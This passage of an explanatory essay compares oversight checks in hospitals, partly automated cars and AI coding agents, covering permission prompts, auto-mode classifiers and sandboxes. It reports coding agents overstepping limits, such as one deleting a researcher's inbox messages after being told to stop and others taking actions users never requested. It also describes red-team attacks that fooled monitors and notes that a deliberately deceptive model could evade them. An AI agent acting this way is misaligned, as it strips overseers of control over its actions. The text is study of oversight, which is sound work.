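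Blocking also works only if people are able to comply. If the Norwegian hospital had made scanning unskippable, its nurses could not have given 22% of the drugs on their rounds, because those drugs had no barcode. They would have had to leave patients untreated or find a workaround that looked like a proper scan in the log. Before blocking skipped scans, hospitals need barcodes on every drug, wristbands that survive a shower, and carts that fit through the door. Koppel and colleagues wrote that, with rare exceptions, it should be "easier to follow policy than work around it".

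The evidence for repair is less rigorous than the evidence for blocking. Koppel and colleagues report that changes to the scanners and to hospital policy reduced several workarounds, but they give no figures, and the Dutch proposal to hand drug rounds to technicians still needs a trial. Repair has the advantage of not depending on anyone's attention. A barcode on a drug is as useful when seven patients are waiting as it is on a quiet morning, whereas the effect of the Pennsylvania alert was already fading after three months.

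## Driver attention checks in partly automated cars

A partly automated car steers and brakes while a person watches for its mistakes, which reverses the roles in the hospital checks. People who watch a machine for long tend to stop paying attention, so carmakers have added a second check, in which the car monitors the driver's attention. Researchers have filmed volunteers for a month at a time to see how they respond to this monitoring.

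### Level 2 as an oversight tier

SAE International, which writes engineering standards, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, explains the lower levels. Level 0 means no automation. A Level 1 system helps with one driving task, for example by holding a set speed and keeping a distance from the car in front. A Level 2 system helps with two, usually by also keeping the car in the middle of its lane. At Levels 3 and 4 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it does so anywhere.

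At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even while the car steers. They must watch the road throughout, notice hazards and automation failures, and be ready to take over at any moment. Level 2 is therefore a strict oversight tier with no sanctioned autonomy, because the rules never allow the car to drive unwatched. A driver who reads messages for ten seconds gives the car ten seconds of effective autonomy, during which it drives unwatched as a Level 3 car would, but with only Level 2 equipment.

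People are bad at this kind of supervision. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reviewed the research in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Several studies found that drivers do more unrelated things in Level 2 mode than when driving unaided. One found that drivers did considerably more unrelated things with a carmaker's later system, which steered for longer stretches, than with its earlier one. Improving the system can therefore make drivers worse at supervising it.

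### How a car checks its driver

Cars can't measure a driver's attention directly, so they infer it from behaviour. Some have sensors that detect touch on the steering wheel or measure torque, the turning force the driver applies to it. Others have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head. Hands on the wheel are a poor indicator of attention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, told Fortune (2022) that it is "really easy to have a hand on the wheel" while completely disengaged from driving.

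When the car doesn't detect the expected behaviour, it issues increasingly insistent warnings. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot, Tesla's basic Level 2 system.

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon, flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly | None | None |
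| 2 | The icon turns red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon and a notice that automatic steering is off for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | The car slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot until the next drive |

The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10, though the system sometimes skipped stages. A driver could end the sequence before the last stage by turning the wheel slightly or using certain controls. Carmakers start with mild warnings to avoid annoying drivers or startling them into swerving. The lockout is a hard stop like the one the Pennsylvania hospitals tried for a dangerous drug combination, but it takes effect only after the driver has ignored several milder warnings.

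### What 14 new Autopilot users learned

Researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent a Model 3 to each of 14 people who had never used partial automation. The volunteers had half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road, then used the car as their own for a month. Cameras recorded the driver's face and hands, the screen and the road. Trained annotators coded the footage around each warning, frame by frame.

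The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% stopped at the first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and three others had the remaining four.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
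| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Warnings that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Meanwhile, drivers became less attentive in the seconds around the reminders. The share of that time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's screen rose by nine points, as did the share spent on things like phones and food. Drivers who let go of the wheel after a reminder ended did so about a second sooner in week four than in week one.

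Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before a warning, and how quickly they had to respond to keep it from escalating. A driver who turns the wheel slightly and goes straight back to a phone resembles Alter's workers, who kept pressing the return key to get through a compulsory course, or a programmer who approves an agent's requests without reading them.

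### Why the warning count misleads

Drivers spent no less time under warning at the end of the month than at the start. Multiplying the study's estimated rates by its estimated durations gives about 16 minutes of warnings per 1,000 miles in the first week and about 17 in the fourth. Long warnings became rarer, but short ones became more common. An official who tracked only lockouts and escalations would see a large improvement, with lockouts down from nine to one in a month.

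Counting every reminder would also mislead, because about half of them came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it hard enough for the sensor to register. Of the nine lockouts in which the researchers could see the driver's hands, eight began with a hand on the wheel. A rise in reminders might mean that drivers were neglecting the road, or only that they were resting their hands more lightly. The researchers could tell from the footage that drivers were letting go more often.

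The reminder also took drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time in the ten seconds before an initial reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. Most of the glances away from the road during the reminder shifted to the screen where it appeared. A reminder lasted only about three seconds on average, so each distraction was small, but it had no benefit for a driver who already had a hand on the wheel and eyes on the road.

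None of this shows whether the drivers were in more danger by the end of the month. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) cites other research in which longer lapses of attention carried a greater risk of a crash, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones might be an improvement. At some point, though, lapses become so frequent that the moments of attention between them are of little use. The study can't show where that point lies. Its 14 drivers were new to both the car and Autopilot, and the researchers analysed only the warnings and the ten seconds on either side. In about a third of the initial reminders, they couldn't tell where the driver was looking.

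### The Volvo drivers

A second team from IIHS and MIT, led by Ian Reagan, filmed 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, required them to keep their hands on the wheel. During the three years of data collection, Volvo updated the lane-keeping software and later the attention reminders, so the researchers compared volunteers who drove before either update, after only the first, or after both.

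All three groups ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third group, which had the newest reminders, didn't become more distracted over the month, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time it used the system.

The study does not show that the new reminders stopped the decline, or that they made drivers more distracted from the start. After the second group, the researchers began recruiting only people who drove a lot on motorways, so the third group differed in its drivers as well as its software. Reagan told IIHS that the team "couldn't say for sure" that the software caused the differences, and that his takeaway was that all three groups were more distracted with the system on.

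An earlier IIHS and MIT study of ten S90 drivers also found that attention declined with use. After a month with Pilot Assist, the drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS corrected its original, lower estimates to these figures after finding mistakes in how its staff had coded the video. Because the study had only ten drivers, the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

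### Cameras and two fatal Ford crashes

The cars in both newer studies are now old. The 2020 Tesla had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot didn't yet use it to monitor attention. Tesla and Ford now track the driver's eyes and head, which should be better evidence of attention than a hand on the wheel. The NTSB report of March 2026 examines what happened when this kind of monitoring failed.

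In two crashes in early 2024, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary car on a motorway at night. In each, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered. Three people in the other cars died. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, issued a warning if the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, then added louder sounds and vibration, and finally braked. But any look at the road lasting at least a fifth of a second restarted the count.

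The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. Each look at the road restarted the count, so the system recorded him as attentive and gave no warning in that time. The NTSB estimates that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

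The Philadelphia driver was drunk, driving at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone and probably using her phone. The car's camera system recorded her as looking towards the road for the last five seconds. Investigators tested the same model and found that its system couldn't tell whether a driver was paying attention to the road or to an object in their line of sight.

The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, who it found were distracted because they relied too much on the automation. It also found that the car probably couldn't handle hazards like these on its own. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control doesn't slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford worried that the car would brake for signs and bridges. Ford's owner's manual warns that cruise control isn't a crash avoidance system, but it doesn't mention this limit, one of the most dangerous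 that drivers are expected to cover for.

BlueCruise had these failures even though IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated it favourably against its competitors. The NTSB considers a camera combined with a torque sensor an improvement on a torque sensor alone. It also approved of Ford limiting hands-free mode to motorways the company has mapped and selected. Much like a sandbox for an AI agent, this limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

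The crashes also show the limits of the official figures. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an owners' forum. US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data its cars transmit, while Ford's data programmes weren't built to detect such crashes. A high count may therefore partly reflect better detection, just as a hospital's low count of logged overrides may leave out workarounds that the log can't record.

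### Tesla's own position on attention

Teslas on American roads use two Level 2 systems. Autopilot steers and controls speed within a lane, and Full Self-Driving (FSD) also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes. Tesla says both require a "fully attentive" driver, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). But over several years, the company has both tightened its attention checks and promised to relax them.

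The tightening followed pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. While investigating Autopilot in 2022, the agency took the view that a system can be defective even if the driver misused it. In 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles, nearly all its cars on American roads, so that Autopilot would do more to keep drivers attentive.

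Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has instead pushed for fewer reminders. *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers* (Bishop, 2023) reported that he had agreed with a suggestion to stop reminding people to hold the wheel once they had driven 10,000 miles with FSD. In August 2025, Tesla or its representatives announced that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention" and that later versions would have fewer "nags".

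NHTSA asked Tesla about both statements in a letter from Tanya Topka, the director of its Office of Defects Investigation. The letter mainly concerned a new message to drivers whom the car had identified as drowsy. The message read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), a press release from Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi's office that cites WIRED. Topka objected that the message promoted FSD to people who might be unable to supervise it, encouraged them to rely on it too much and implied that FSD could drive safely without supervision. She asked Tesla to reconcile the message with the instructions in its manuals for drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and remain attentive.

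The message offers Level 2 automation to the drivers least able to pay attention, which is the one thing the system requires of them. Help staying in the lane might still make a tired person safer if they are going to keep driving anyway. But in 2020 IIHS noted that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown the safety benefits from lane centring that adaptive cruise control seemed to offer. That evidence is dated, because FSD has changed a great deal since.

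Musk went further in November, when he called the car "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and predicted that Tesla would soon let people text (Rogelberg 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). In December, an owner wrote that the latest version of FSD had given no warning while they looked at their phone, and asked whether they could text and drive. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Jalopnik, *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive*). Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state, and the Model Y manual forbids using a handheld device with Autopilot.

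Tesla has therefore probably loosened its checks, though this rests on statements by its chief executive and one owner, which are much weaker evidence than a month of filmed driving. If it has, the company is leading the drift away from supervision and drivers are following. Tesla would have chosen to relax the reminders each time, but it has never announced that FSD no longer needs a supervisor. FSD would still be classed as Level 2 while the car let drivers supervise it less. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Autopilot study, told Rogelberg that encouraging drivers to multitask would invalidate the existing safety assessments, because they assume the driver is still involved.

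Some drivers have gone further. In September 2026 Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transportation secretary about 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that NBC News had found and that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. The videos can't show how common the behaviour is, because people post them for being striking. One owner's explanation, quoted in Popa (2026), *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, is more informative: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." NASA's engineers had come to accept their damaged seals in much the same way, because the shuttle kept returning safely.

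Drivers who look away also depend on the car to alert them when they need to look up. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded an investigation into whether FSD alerts drivers when glare or dust obscures its cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine incidents, one fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact.

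Europe has focused more on what drivers know. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and drivers there must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before using it. In October, Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe after German objections that it was misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Both steps should help people who think the car drives itself, but they may do less for people who know the rule and have stopped following it. The volunteers in the Autopilot study had been trained, and the NTSB found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two Ford crashes or in its earlier Level 2 investigations.

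### Which behaviour the reminders reward

Mueller and colleagues found that drivers responded to reminders faster after the first week and let far fewer escalate. Even the driver with 12 lockouts grew quicker to respond, and they judge that slowing the car and locking the driver out deters serious misuse. Drivers learned to do what the system required, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that those trained to think that attention means "nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

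Designers therefore have to decide which driver behaviour should end or prevent a warning. The NTSB compared Ford's system with the tests of Euro NCAP, a European body that rates car safety, and the difference is large.

| Check | What triggers a warning | What resets the check |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, 2020 Tesla | No turning force on the wheel for a short time | A slight turn of the wheel |
| BlueCruise, 2022 Ford | Five seconds of looking away without a break | A fifth of a second looking at the road |
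| Euro NCAP's test for repeated glances | Ten seconds of looking away in total within 30 seconds | Two seconds looking at the road |

Euro NCAP also expects a warning after a single look away of more than three seconds. A driver can still learn the timing of these checks, but can pass them only by looking at the road long enough to see something. The San Antonio driver's pattern of glances would have been more likely to trigger a warning under these checks, although a two-second look at the road would have restarted that count too.

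The NTSB asked NHTSA to require systems that detect when short glances away from the road add up, and that can tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object in front of them. The NTSB can only make recommendations, and it had already asked NHTSA for monitoring standards in 2020. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

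Mueller and colleagues suggest having the check keep track of a driver's earlier reminders. Autopilot treated the fortieth reminder of a trip much like the first, so drivers who answered promptly faced no penalty. A system could instead escalate sooner for drivers who keep triggering reminders, which would penalize short lapses as well as long ones. The researchers call this idea speculative, and it would need a more accurate sensor. About half of Autopilot's reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, so escalating sooner might also lock out people who were paying attention.

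Drivers can watch the road without supervising the car, because their minds wander or because they see a hazard but expect the car to deal with it. For this reason the NTSB prefers systems designed to keep drivers involved over ones that only detect when they stop being involved. Some systems share the steering with the driver and hold the lane a little less precisely. Drivers can feel the imperfection, and they rely on the car less. This works only when drivers have their hands on the wheel, so it can't help in the hands-free mode that both Fords were using when they crashed.

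## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

An AI coding agent that asks permission before it acts needs the programmer's attention only when it stops, whereas a partly automated car needs its driver's attention all the time. But an agent can stop hundreds of times a day, and users approve nearly every request. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published detailed figures on how users respond and announced that a second AI model would answer most of the requests instead.

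### How a coding agent asks

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a login page. The model responds with an action, like reading a file, changing code or running a command. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished.

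A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before an AI agent carries it out. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative that March, the agent asked by default before every file write and shell command. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, and it can do almost anything the programmer could do on the same computer. On paper, the agent could do little without a person's approval except read files.

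Programmers also review the finished code, but this doesn't replace permission prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data, and reading a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval designs in commercial products and finds that the typical prompt is a raw command on a single line, the least informative presentation. Users see more when they approve a file edit, which comes with a preview of the changed lines, or a plan, which lists the steps.

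### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode, and 97% according to the August figures. Most requests are routine, so it is hard to judge how well users review them from the approval rate alone. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer approves 99.1% of real requests, more than Claude Code's users do, but it rejected 90.3% of the dangerous actions in one test.

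The settings people choose are better evidence. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 25% is a better measure of regular use, because the 62% includes anyone who once clicked "don't ask again" on a harmless command. Some of the sessions that started with prompts off may have run in a sandbox, where prompts matter less, but Anthropic's figures don't separate them.

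Standing permissions are another gap in oversight. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all these rules let the agent run practically anything, usually because they covered every program in a common programming language. OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, according to Trębacz and colleagues. One employee had given the agent standing permission to start another agent with no checks at all. Both companies offer these settings, so using them doesn't break the vendor's rules, though it may break an employer's.

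Independent surveys suggest that the people who do see prompts often don't read them. Of the 107 practitioners Salerno and colleagues asked about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they would read nothing if they had a three-hour deadline. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster".

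Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and compared how they treated an AI agent's code with how they treated its actions. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could be due to chance. However, developers who looked at the line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without close review, possibly because they had something concrete to check.

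Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could injure someone, also reported less scrutiny than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions, mostly because respondents had finished too quickly. Still, training on the risks seems unlikely to make developers review more closely.

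Oversight tiers usually set an agent's autonomy by type of work, allowing more for testing and less for security. Developers reported this pattern, but differences between types of work explained only 2.1% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Two colleagues under the same rule may therefore supervise the same work very differently. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the permission requests they still received.

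### The planted command

To test whether people notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, its automated check.

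The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, and subtraction gives the remaining counts.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an organisation requires both the person and the automated check to allow a command before it runs, adding the average tester to auto mode raises the number of commands caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because testers rejected 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If the two kinds of mistake had been unrelated, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. The gap is uncertain because the numbers are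 small, but it suggests that some commands look harmless to both people and software, which makes a second check less useful.

The testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, and testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so sending people fewer prompts would probably not be enough. The Baltimore hospital that removed its medium-severity drug alerts also saw only a small improvement.

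There are good reasons to distrust the exact figure. Anthropic paid for the study and sells the product that came out ahead. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything, whereas 30.8% of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they take more care at work than on personal projects. Programmers checking a command that affects their own company's database might well catch more than the testers' 13.6%. But even if they caught three times as many as the testers, auto mode would still catch more than twice as many as they did. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones, so it does not score well simply by blocking everything.

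People rejected far more actions in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

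The two studies differ in many ways that could matter. Yan's participants saw 18 prompts that described, in plain language, actions they were likely to have an opinion about, while the testers saw lines of code, sometimes after 50 others. Some of the unrequested actions in Yan's study were also close to helpful, and 88% of the people who approved every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. So 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention, and it may reflect the use of raw commands as prompts as much as the people reading them.

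Yan's other two groups saw fewer prompts. In one, a model approved the safe actions and sent the participant ten of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who saw everything. In the other group, participants set a rule in advance of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which deferred the decision until the action came up, and they then usually approved it. This group blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, and a person had approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The "never" rules blocked all 31 actions they covered.

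Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment ended, so the comparison with that group is slightly less reliable than the others. But an oversight tier that requires approval works much like an "ask" rule, because both leave the decision to someone who, at that moment, mostly wants the job finished.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox works whether or not anyone is paying attention, because the operating system confines the agent to certain folders and usually blocks internet access. The agent runs commands within those limits without asking. When it needs something outside them, the command fails or the agent has to request permission. Anthropic's documentation page *permission modes* distinguishes the sandbox, which limits what an action can reach once it runs, from permission settings, which control whether the agent asks first.

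Trębacz and colleagues use a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI to show how much this saves. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone.

Each of those 720 stalls the agent until the user comes back, though many are mundane, such as fetching a web page or running a simple script. According to Trębacz and colleagues, frustrated users switch to a mode with no sandbox. Anthropic adds that anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. A strict sandbox can therefore push people to work without one, much as a hospital that refused every unscanned drug would push its nurses to fake scans.

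A sandbox also doesn't prevent mistakes inside it. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

### Auto mode and the engineer who built his own

Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built his own filter for permission prompts, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic. His colleagues hated monitoring the prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them turn the prompts off. The filter sent each proposed action to a small AI model, approved the routine 90% automatically and forwarded anything sensitive to a person over the company's chat system. Zhou dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode.

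In Alter's terms, this is an obstacle and an improvised way around it, followed by a vendor making much the same idea the official procedure. The filter was also better than the obvious workaround because a person still saw the sensitive cases.

Auto mode takes each proposed action through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. It always blocks what the user has forbidden and accepts narrow permissions, such as one for a particular test command. It suspends the very broad permissions described above, which would otherwise let commands skip the check.
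2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and reverse such edits later. The first time the agent wants to read something outside the folder, Claude Code asks the user.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't sway it. It doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages either, since an attacker could hide instructions there.
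4. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the case again at more length. In Anthropic's tests the quick pass stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second look cut this to 0.4%.
5. If the classifier still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and asks the user. In runs that nobody is attending there is no one to ask, so the action doesn't run and the agent carries on without it.

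The classifier also enforces limits that the user types in the conversation. If a programmer tells the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it, the classifier blocks attempts to publish. But it finds these limits by rereading the conversation each time, and the software shortens long conversations to save space, so the instruction can disappear. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

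OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, has a model instead of the user review requests to go outside the sandbox. The sandbox and its limits stay the same, according to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*. In the snapshot above, the model approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720. Claude Code users can also combine auto mode with a sandbox, but the two are separate settings.

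### What still gets through

Anthropic reports several miss rates for auto mode, which measure different things. The classifier missed 11% of planted commands. In an earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 actions from real sessions at Anthropic in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

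In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean something up hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. To prevent this mistake, the documentation now requires an approval to name both the action and what specifically makes it dangerous.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, then spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks that succeeded to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This includes the attacks Anthropic had used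 to strengthen it, so the rate on new ones may be higher. But Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points, so ordinary work should produce fewer misses.

To measure harm in actual use, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, comparable to deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

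This is the only one of Anthropic's comparisons that deals with real damage, but it is also the weakest evidence that auto mode prevents it. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic hasn't published. If the safety systems flagged ten in every thousand manual sessions and thirty in every thousand auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would be slightly worse, with 0.72 seriously harmful sessions per thousand compared with 0.63 under manual approval.

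People also choose the mode to suit the job. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic also recommends this. If many users work this way, manual sessions include more of the work in which a mistake can destroy a live database, so serious harm would be more common in them even if manual checking were the better method.

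Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Trajectory Labs tried 72 such attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's model with Auto-review. The Claude result is impressive for the models but is little evidence that auto mode helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude's newest models with no checks running. The OpenAI result is better evidence that a reviewer helps, because 19.03% of attempts succeeded without Auto-review, which means it stopped more than two-thirds of them. OpenAI has since updated Auto-review.

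Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about agent security, accepted that asking people to approve everything doesn't work, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch a project whose ordinary-looking setup instructions install a malicious program, and he prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything worth stealing or breaking. OpenAI is also cautious about its own reviewer, Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it into approving commands. They also report that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmless-looking request or stay inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't monitor.

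### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users move away from approving actions in advance as they gain experience. New users let the agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

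That is a reasonable reading, but a 9% interruption rate can't show how closely people watch during the other 91% of turns. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correcting, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to continue, so some may have trusted it from the beginning.

The most common reason for interrupting an agent was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Similarly, nearly two-thirds of the developers Wu and colleagues studied said they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, and only 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching an agent seems to be a good way to keep it on task, but it is less clear that watching stops a dangerous command, which may finish in a second. Yan describes a safety researcher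 who told an agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to.

Watching an agent also requires someone to be there. Most turns are short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. By August, Zhou was running three or four sessions at once. He once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three finished pieces of code to review in the morning. Review afterward works well for code that isn't yet in use, but it can't stop an agent from deleting a database.

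Human involvement is also lower on complex tasks when customers build their own agents with Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. A person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic treats these figures as upper limits because the model that classified the actions tended to label them as having human involvement when there was none.

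Anthropic uses the study to argue that governments shouldn't require approval of every action and should instead ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The prompt data support the argument against requiring approval. But Anthropic sells agents, so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and a regulator would find it much harder to check whether someone was "in a position" to intervene than whether they clicked a button. The study also mostly covers programming, where people can run the result to see if it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower in fields where checking an agent's output takes as much expertise as producing it.

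### Repair or accepted drift

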